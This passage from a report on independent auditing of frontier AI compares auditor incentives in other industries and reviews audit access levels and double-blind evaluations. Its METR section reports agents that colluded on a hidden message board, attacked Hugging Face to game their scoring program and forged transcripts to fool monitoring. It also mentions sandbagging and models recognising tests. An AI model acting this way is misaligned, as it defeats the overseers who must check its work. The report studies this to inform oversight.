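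The threat of losing a license could discipline auditors even if no buyer cared about quality. It would work much like the vigilant incentive, with the license taking the place of the payment that the government can take back. But the threat is less believable when auditors are scarce. If only two or three firms could test for a particular danger, officials would be reluctant to revoke a license because doing so might leave some developers without a verifier. Irwin reported in November 2026 that too few people have the right skills to staff IVOs for a strong oversight system.

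According to Fathom, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework calls for licensing and pooled funding for evaluators, along with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. Anthropic is a likely customer for these audits, so its support for such safeguards suggests that Scholl's concern about incentives is reasonable. It also suggests that Anthropic thinks good rules could address the problem.

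Specialization is another possible benefit of a market. A firm that tests only for biological risks can reuse its tools and staff across clients, and may finish a thorough audit in less time than a generalist needs for a superficial one. This would reduce the cost of delay, which is the main factor in the developer's choice of auditor. But a specialist needs enough clients to stay in business, and there are very few frontier developers. A specialist with no close competitors would have less reason to fear losing clients over a strict verdict, but also less pressure to improve.

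Freedman and Hadfield's main argument for a market is still that it would build expertise outside the AI companies. They say outsiders currently have no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre practices. More outside experts would help with that, whatever one thinks of the market that employs them.

Freedman and Hadfield also think that the field already has much of the technical talent it needs. Irwin's reporting suggests otherwise, but the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the organizations Freedman and Hadfield name may know how to test a frontier model and still have too few people to test every important model on a developer's schedule. More demand would help pay for training, but only if clients pay for thorough work. If clients usually chose the $1 million, three-week audit, the market would not support many senior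 researchers, who could probably earn more at a developer.

Expertise also helps auditors find dangers, but it does not make them more willing to report what they find. Bova and co-authors note that people qualified to work in an industry are often also qualified to regulate it, and that shared backgrounds and contacts can lead regulators and industry workers to think about risks in the same self-serving way. An expert auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract may understand a worrying test result and still accept a generous explanation for it.

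## What happened when other industries let firms hire their inspectors

Companies in many industries choose and pay the people who check them. The best evidence on how this works comes from a randomized experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state regulator, they changed the auditors' incentives at some factories but not at others, then had other experts measure the pollution.

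### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required some of its dirtier factories to have a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The court that set up the system added safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

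These rules resemble the licensing that Freedman relies on to keep verifiers strict, but they did not work. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. Competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were often skipping measurements.

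The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. At about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor by lottery and paid 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The remaining factories kept the old system.

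Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73% of their readings were in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the smoke themselves, 59% of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones, which strongly supports Scholl's view that incentives shape what auditors report.

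About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest factories the most reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

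The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Random assignment might have caused most of the change, or it might have had little effect without the repeat measurements. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus mattered, because reported pollution jumped at the factories under the new rules just when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus on its own.

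Duflo and colleagues expected the rules to depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if some of their measurements were repeated. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. A legislator who copied only one of the rules therefore could not cite Gujarat as proof that it would work.

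The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. But the reform ran for only two years, and they warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Car inspections in New York and Chile

Car inspections provide better evidence on whether auditors become more lenient when they have more competitors, which the Gujarat experiment did not test. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study period. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles.

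Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Most garages also do repairs, so losing a customer could cost them far more than the inspection fee. Each additional rival nearby raised the pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors Bennett and colleagues took into account. This is a small effect on an average pass rate of 93%. At the low end, each additional rival led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

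The number of nearby rivals was not random, so cars in areas with more rivals might have differed in ways the data missed. But other results point to leniency. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and universities, had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when there were more facilities nearby.

Competition also had almost no effect where cheating was harder. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but some of the car's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone drives it for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and made almost no difference for newer ones. A fairly small change in the test seems to have removed most of the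 harm from competition.

Each nearby rival raised pass rates by about 0.29 percentage points at new garages, compared with 0.07 at established ones. This is a bad sign for AI auditing, where most licensed verifiers would be new and looking for their first customers. Enforcement did not solve the problem either, although in 2010 New York made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of its inspection facilities, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

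Swedish inspection stations have also passed more cars where they faced more competition, even though Sweden lets inspection companies set their own prices and forbids them to sell repairs. Garages' inability to compete on price and their profits from repairs may therefore not fully explain the leniency in New York.

The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to study what happened when the government let in new competitors. When a new rival entered, cars inspected at existing companies became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the combined emissions and safety inspection. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so companies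 rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

Leniency increased most when a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where the market was already very competitive. Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new company opened, which suggests existing companies were building a reputation for easy passes.

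Competition cut inspection times by an average of 26%, but it did not improve other aspects of service, such as cleanliness or signage. The researchers could not tell whether inspectors had become more efficient or less careful. A developer's customers would have the same difficulty if an AI auditor cut its audit time from twelve weeks to three.

In their April draft, the researchers argued that the incentive problem was so severe that the only solution was to give each area a single inspection company. A later version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), is more cautious and describes this arrangement as effective at reducing approval rates. Both versions count against Hadfield and Clark's hope that easy switching between private regulators would keep the market healthy. The case for having several private regulators is stronger in AI than in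 car inspection, though, because car inspection methods are fairly standard and nobody has yet established the best way to test a frontier model.

### Smart-contract audits

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or moves money automatically. If a thief exploits a flaw in it, the money is usually gone for good. The law generally doesn't require developers to have these programs audited, and auditors need no license, so this market is much like a voluntary AI audit scheme without a government licensing body.

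In *Auditing Smart Contracts* (2025), Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues studied 4,108 financial services built on smart contracts and launched between January 2020 and January 2025. They matched the services to reports from more than 100 auditors and bounty programs and to a database of over 300 security breaches. About 46% of the services had hired an auditor before launch. Audits were more common among services that relied on outside data such as market prices, ran on several blockchains, or had raised money from investors. Many of the audited services had more to protect or more ways to be attacked.

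Audited services were more likely to suffer a breach than unaudited ones, probably because riskier services were more likely to seek an audit. When Landsman and colleagues compared audited services with similar unaudited ones, they found no reliable difference in the chance of a breach or the money lost. In August 2022, the FBI urged investors to check whether a service had been audited. Audits then became more common among services governed by their users, but the researchers again found no reliable evidence that having an audit of any kind reduced breaches.

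These results do not prove that the average audit is useless. Only 4% of the services suffered a breach within six months of launch, so a modest benefit could be hard to detect. The study also found that services audited by the most prominent firms had fewer breaches and smaller losses, but the researchers classed firms as "top-tier" by market share, not by how thoroughly they worked. More careful developers may also hire better-known auditors. The researchers used several methods to allow for this possibility, but acknowledge that these methods cannot rule it out completely.

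Bounty programs also appeared to help. They usually run after launch and pay independent researchers for the flaws they find, with larger rewards for more serious ones. In the model by Bova and colleagues, however, bounties discouraged good auditing. Companies in that model behaved safely whenever a good auditor was watching. The results may differ because most software flaws are mistakes, which developers keep making even when they know someone is looking. AI companies could make mistakes too, but they could also decide to skip a safety test.

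In the three months after a breach at a client, an auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share, roughly a fifth of the average share of a top-tier firm. After six months, the loss was no longer measurable. Publicity also affected the recovery. After a hacker took $600 million from Poly Network in 2021, the auditor CertiK quickly published a detailed analysis and regained market share, while its rival Hacken said little and lost more.

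After six major hacks, new services that relied on outside data became about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a top-tier auditor and about 5 points less likely to choose a lesser-known one. Reputation can therefore push a market toward better auditors, as Freedman would hope. But smart contracts are a favorable case for reputation, because nearly 80% of breaches happen within six months of launch and the average breach costs more than $20 million.

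### Credit ratings, company accounts and online platforms

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned large numbers of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could take its business to another. The federal inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

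Many people also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so leniency was not the only cause. But research summarized by Duflo and colleagues supports the incentive explanation. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Another comparison found that when an agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake, its ratings differed more from those of an agency paid by investors. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that competition did not help, since ratings became more generous when a third agency entered the bond market.

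The rating agencies had valuable reputations to protect, but while house prices kept rising, generous ratings were hard to tell from accurate ones. By the time the difference was obvious, investors around the world had relied on thousands of generous ratings.

The best-known failure in financial auditing is Arthur Andersen's approval of the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, a verdict the Supreme Court later overturned.

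Andersen had revenue of more than $9 billion a year, so the firm had little reason to risk everything for one client. But the partners on the Enron account had much more to gain from keeping it than the firm as a whole did. The threat of losing a license could fail in the same way at a large AI auditor if the people conducting an audit depended on a single developer for their promotions or bonuses.

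American accountants largely policed themselves until 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not. The audited company still pays its auditor, although a committee of its board must now choose the firm.

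Freedman's model draws heavily on this arrangement. It is hard to measure how much the overseer improved audits, because Congress changed many rules at once and left few comparable companies under the old ones. PCAOB staff still reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff choose many audits that look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The PCAOB can find these faults only because accounting has detailed standards for what an auditor must do.

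The first audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act show what can happen without such standards. The law requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply. Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024, and Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, criticized most of the ones he read as repetitive and unambitious. The major accounting firms had written most of them.

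For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, so an auditor must decide what counts as frequent. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY repeated the wording of the law and added Facebook's own definitions, which set the threshold at seven violations in a year. Under its contract with Facebook's parent company, Meta, EY would not interpret the law. Holznagel objects that this lets a platform help set the standard for its own audit.

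EY also declined to reach a conclusion on 14 provisions, including the duty to assess serious risks to society, because the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might find contrary evidence. Holznagel found little sign that the major firms had tested the platforms extensively. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all disclaimed any opinion on how the platforms' algorithms worked, although those that recommend content are one of the main risks the law is meant to address.

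FTI Consulting's audit of X showed that a stricter audit was possible. FTI assessed the company's handling of risks despite an open Commission investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. Holznagel accepts that X may have been less compliant than other platforms. His review also cannot establish whether the other auditors were cautious to keep their clients, to avoid legal trouble, or because the law was vague. It is therefore better evidence of what a weak audit looks like than of Scholl's explanation for why audits are weak.

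### Private testing with a better record

Some private testing has a much better reputation. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) started in Chicago in the 1890s with support from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical products were likely to cause fires. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products against detailed, published standards. UL's inspectors also make unannounced visits to factories to check that the products still match the ones it tested.

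American workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be certified by an approved laboratory, and manufacturers can choose among about twenty, including UL. This resembles Freedman's proposal and may be the best counterexample to the word "always" in Scholl's thesis. But UL ran its testing as a nonprofit until 2012, and its good reputation is not based on an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

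Euro NCAP, which has given cars safety ratings since 1997, gives manufacturers less control. Its members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. Euro NCAP buys cars from dealers or picks them from the production line, crashes them, and publishes a rating of up to five stars. Manufacturers can pay to have a model tested, but they cannot get a Euro NCAP rating from a more lenient organization. In the first round of tests, the Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped making it by the end of 1997.

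Even good tests cover only the dangers they were designed to find. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which just a front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first eleven luxury and near-luxury cars tested this way earned one of the top two ratings, although such cars usually did well in the institute's older tests.

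The table compares these cases by who pays, how soon failures show, and how settled the tests are.

| What is being checked | Who usually pays | When failures become visible | How settled the test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution in Gujarat | The factory | Only if someone measures again | Numerical limits and standard methods |
| Car emissions in New York | The driver | Rarely, for any single car | Standard test, easier to cheat on older cars |
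| Smart contracts | The developer | Often within six months | No common standard |
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | The issuer | Often years later | Models chosen by each agency |
| Online platforms in the EU | The platform | Slowly, and often disputed | Key legal terms left open |
| Electrical products (UL) | The manufacturer | Often soon, through fires or shocks | Detailed published standards |
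| Crash safety (Euro NCAP) | Members or the carmaker | Immediately, in the laboratory | Published and regularly updated |

None of these conditions seems to be enough alone. Gujarat had clear pollution limits and standard measurement methods, but auditors could still invent readings because nobody checked them. Smart-contract failures are quick, public and expensive, yet the average audit had no measurable benefit. UL's customers pay for their own tests, but the system is widely trusted, probably because the standards are detailed, inspectors return to the factories, and a dangerous appliance harms its owner fairly soon.

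Having sellers pay may even have an advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that certification bought by sellers gives the market more information than certification bought by buyers. If good sellers normally get certified, buyers can also infer that a seller without a certificate is probably worse. But this works only if buyers can trust the certificates, and in Gujarat the regulator could learn very little from a factory's clean report.

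### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Under the main proposals, an AI developer would choose and pay its verifier, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Because there are so few developers, losing one would hurt a verifier far more than losing a driver hurts a New York garage. It would be more like Andersen losing Enron, except that Andersen had other clients to rely on and many AI verifiers would not.

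How soon a verifier's failures show depends on the danger. If a verified coding assistant often wrote insecure software, customers would probably find out within months and could blame the verifier. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never lead to an attack, even if its safeguards were poor. A lax verifier's record would then look as good as a strict one's, much as generous mortgage ratings looked sound during the housing boom. Euro NCAP avoids this problem by crashing cars in tests. AI testers can stage a cyberattack in a closed environment, but they cannot safely carry out a biological attack to see whether a model's help would work.

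Frontier AI has no settled standards like UL's. A verifier today would be more like the Digital Services Act auditors, who work from broad legal duties and have clients ready to supply the missing definitions. Government could write more precise requirements, but it would have to revise them often as models changed. Precise requirements can also mislead if developers train their models to pass a known test, as carmakers seem to have designed their cars for familiar crash tests.

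Buyers would provide only part of the pressure for good testing. People want a car that protects them in a crash, so a poor Euro NCAP rating can hurt sales. Drivers have much less reason to care about a strict emissions test, because other people breathe most of the pollution. AI poses both kinds of risk. A data leak hurts the business that uses the system, while an attack on a power grid would mostly hurt other people.

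AI audits are easier to check than factory audits in one respect. The colleges in Gujarat took their repeat measurements days after the auditor's visit, when the pollution might have changed. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a government tester could repeat a verifier's work on the same system months later. That would be a good way to catch a verifier that had skipped tests or invented results, but it would not reveal a danger that the tests could not detect.

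## What outside auditors can examine at AI companies

Even an auditor with every reason to be strict can find only what the developer lets it see and what current tests can reveal. The imaginary developer from the start promised to hold back any model that scored too high on a cyberattack test. An auditor could check on it in several ways, from typing questions into the finished product to studying the inside of the model.

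### Kinds of access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have. These evaluators send prompts through the model's public interface and read the replies. If the model produces working attack code, the auditor has found a real problem. A refusal is less informative, because the model may still be capable of the attack and a determined criminal may find a wording that works. The developer may also be able to read the auditor's prompts and could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

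Auditors can get a better idea of the worst case by testing a version of the model with its safeguards removed. They can measure how well it hacks, then run the same tests on the public version to see how much the safeguards help. But these tests cover only the model the developer provides, and most developers run many others.

Internal records include test logs, incident reports, risk assessments and notes of release decisions. They could show whether our developer ran its cyberattack test before the launch and what the model scored. They also help an auditor avoid drawing the wrong conclusion about a company from an accurate finding about one product. In the cases Brundage and colleagues describe, a company may control its best-known model well but not an internal one, loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its product carefully while leaving the model itself easy to steal.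 Records of computing use can point to models that nobody mentioned, since training a large one takes a lot of computing power. Records are weaker evidence because the company writes them and usually decides which ones to share.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. An auditor with access to them can study the model's internal activity while it answers, or retrain it to see whether hidden abilities emerge. This helps detect "sandbagging", where a model performs worse on a test than it could. But an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether managers followed the release rules, and developers are reluctant to share the weights because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

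Auditors can interview staff to learn what is missing from the records. An engineer might explain that the team reran the cyberattack test until the model scored below the limit and filed only the last result. But staff may know only their own part of the work, or hold back because they worry about their jobs, so an auditor would want to check what they say against the logs.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

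Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before AVERI launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research. Several of his co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models or would benefit from more auditing, but he and his colleagues openly acknowledge that audits at the lower levels can establish little.

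| Level | Scope and length | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; incident records; interviews across teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
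| AAL-3, high | The whole company, over several years | Full access to all models, records and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware, continuously | Several audit teams; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

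Brundage and colleagues place the best existing practice at AAL-1. Their examples include METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Most outside assessments fall short of that level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they called both dates uncertain.

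An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Audits begin to address deliberate deception only at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues say that, at that level, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. The main IVO proposals would have developers pay, so they would not meet this condition.

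The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for frontier developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois requirement. If an audit delayed a launch, the delay could cost far more than the audit fee.

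### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can learn with unusually good access. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart began working together and attacked Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

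OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with a copy of the message board the agents had used. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for any further data. It also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers as well.

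METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR was therefore reconstructing an incident rather than auditing OpenAI against a standard. Judging whether OpenAI was now safe would have required answers to the excluded questions.

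METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered the message board, which other agents had improvised inside a system for downloading software. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Together they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that program, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this went beyond their assigned tasks.

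The agents had also interfered with the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor has to consider that managers may have falsified the records, but also that the model may have altered the logs even if everyone at the company is honest.

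The volume of material was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading at a normal speed for eight hours a day would need roughly 30 working years to read them all. METR had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and its researchers checked selected passages themselves.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR says these analysis agents made errors it did not catch for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.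 METR did not notice the analysis agents lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time it had without them.

METR found a good way to check whether it had most of the evidence. It took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. For the first two visits, however, it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some that METR already had. Each return visit led METR to revise its report substantially.

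OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The pressure that Scholl attributes to a market can thus also affect an auditor that charges nothing, if it needs the company's permission to return.

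The incident also raises doubts about audits timed to a product launch. According to OpenAI, the main model in the attack was a research model it did not intend to release, so an auditor hired to approve new products might never have seen it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some evaluators want outside testing during training instead. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, said public release was no longer the important barrier to harm.

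### AVERI's double-blind evaluation

Outside testers often cannot keep both their questions and the developer's model secret. The developer may see questions sent to its computers, but it has to hand over the model's weights if the testers use their own computers. In August 2026, Google announced a pilot that avoided both problems (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, using unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

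The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything held in memory. In the procedure described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the enclave first produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks this against the software it has agreed to. Google then sends in the model's weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. The model answers inside the enclave, which releases the results to the agreed recipients and then shuts down.

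In the AVERI test, only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff judged the answers. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the process, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester saw the weights and that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British government's AI institute had used only public material, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

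AVERI still had to trust Google on several points. In the full design, the tester inspects the developer's code, or the software confirms that any hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Gemini depends on proprietary code, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code that nobody had checked in either way. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code to confirm that the two matched. Google owned both the model and the cloud service, and its own services signed and verified the fingerprint, even though an enclave is supposed to protect its users from a dishonest cloud provider.

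Trask and colleagues disclose all this, although half of them work at Google. Their report gives no scores for Gemini's answers, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model's safety. The method also protects the questions without giving the tester a deeper view of the model. AVERI saw Gemini's replies to its prompts, much as it would have through the public interface. An enclave by itself also cannot prove that the weights inside it are the ones customers use. An auditor would have to compare the tested model with the public one, a check Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2.

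### Shortages of people and reliable tests

Deeper access is useful only if there are people qualified to use it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills that IVOs need, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or related questions about how AI companies govern themselves. Training more of them may take longer than many supporters realize. Nat Purser of AVERI called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", though she thought the difficulty could be overcome.

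Many people who already have the skills have worked for the companies they would audit, and some still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company but let other team members own them if they disclosed it. They warn that excluding all shareholders might leave too few qualified people.

Testing can also require expensive materials. One evaluator told Axios that a responsible test of whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, as much as some entire audits in the AAL estimates.

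The heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their businesses. On September 18, 2026, more than 100 experts set out what this would require in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories included Brundage, Chowdhury, Freedman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions to protect customers' data. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and be able to go directly to its board. Companies should not be able to retaliate over unflattering findings, and such findings should not threaten evaluators' funding.

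METR's access at OpenAI fell short of this standard. METR had to request data, while an employee investigating the break-in could presumably have searched the company's systems. The letter would also allow only temporary redactions for specific purposes, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, whereas OpenAI's right to redact was broader. But the letter's recommendation that each company bring in several evaluation organizations with different expertise would increase demand for people who are already scarce. Companies have since signed contracts with evaluators, which are separate from these recommendations.

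The science of testing is also immature. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while many questions about that science remained. Brundage and colleagues point out that some benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to, and that attempts to provoke dangerous behavior depend heavily on the tester's skill. Models can also recognize some tests, so they may behave differently during an evaluation than in ordinary use. Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, which limits how much a pass should reassure anyone.

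### What more money and time would change

A larger budget would ease several of these limits. An auditor could buy more computing power and better test materials, and pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. The double-blind method would also benefit because, according to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code reviews now limit it more than computing costs do. More money would relieve the staff shortage only gradually, since new auditors need training and experience.

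Scholl's concern about speed and cost applies to this kind of work. If METR had stopped after its first two days, it would have relied on a few hundred transcripts that OpenAI had picked. An auditor that had promised a quick verdict would have had good reason to stop there. The free credits were worth $400,000, as much as some complete AAL-1 audits might cost. An auditor that worked for a fixed fee and paid its own computing bills would therefore have been tempted to run fewer checks. Readers of the report might not have noticed what was missing.

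A bigger budget would not give an auditor the right to inspect a developer. If a developer refused to share its computing records, more money would not help an auditor discover a model that the company had hidden. Public funding does not guarantee access either. Britain's publicly funded AISI has no clients to please, but it could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A law could require developers to give access to both private auditors and public testers.

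Auditors are also limited to the tests that exist. Research may eventually produce better ways to detect sandbagging or check the work of AI analysts, but paying for that research does not guarantee results in time for a launch. Until better methods exist, a government laboratory and a private IVO with the same access would miss many of the same dangers, even if both tried hard to find them.

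## How a passed audit can create false confidence

Since every audit misses some dangers, a pass can make it less likely that a system is dangerous but can't rule it out. False confidence is the gap between what people infer from a pass and what the audit supports. Auditors have worried about it for years. Apollo Research, one of the field's main evaluators, explained what it hoped to achieve in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) and accepted that audits might do more harm than good by making people too confident. An auditor might honestly overestimate what its tests had established, or a developer might use the audit to cover for poor safety practices. Apollo Research expected careful communication and better tests to keep these risks small.

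### How much a pass should reassure anyone

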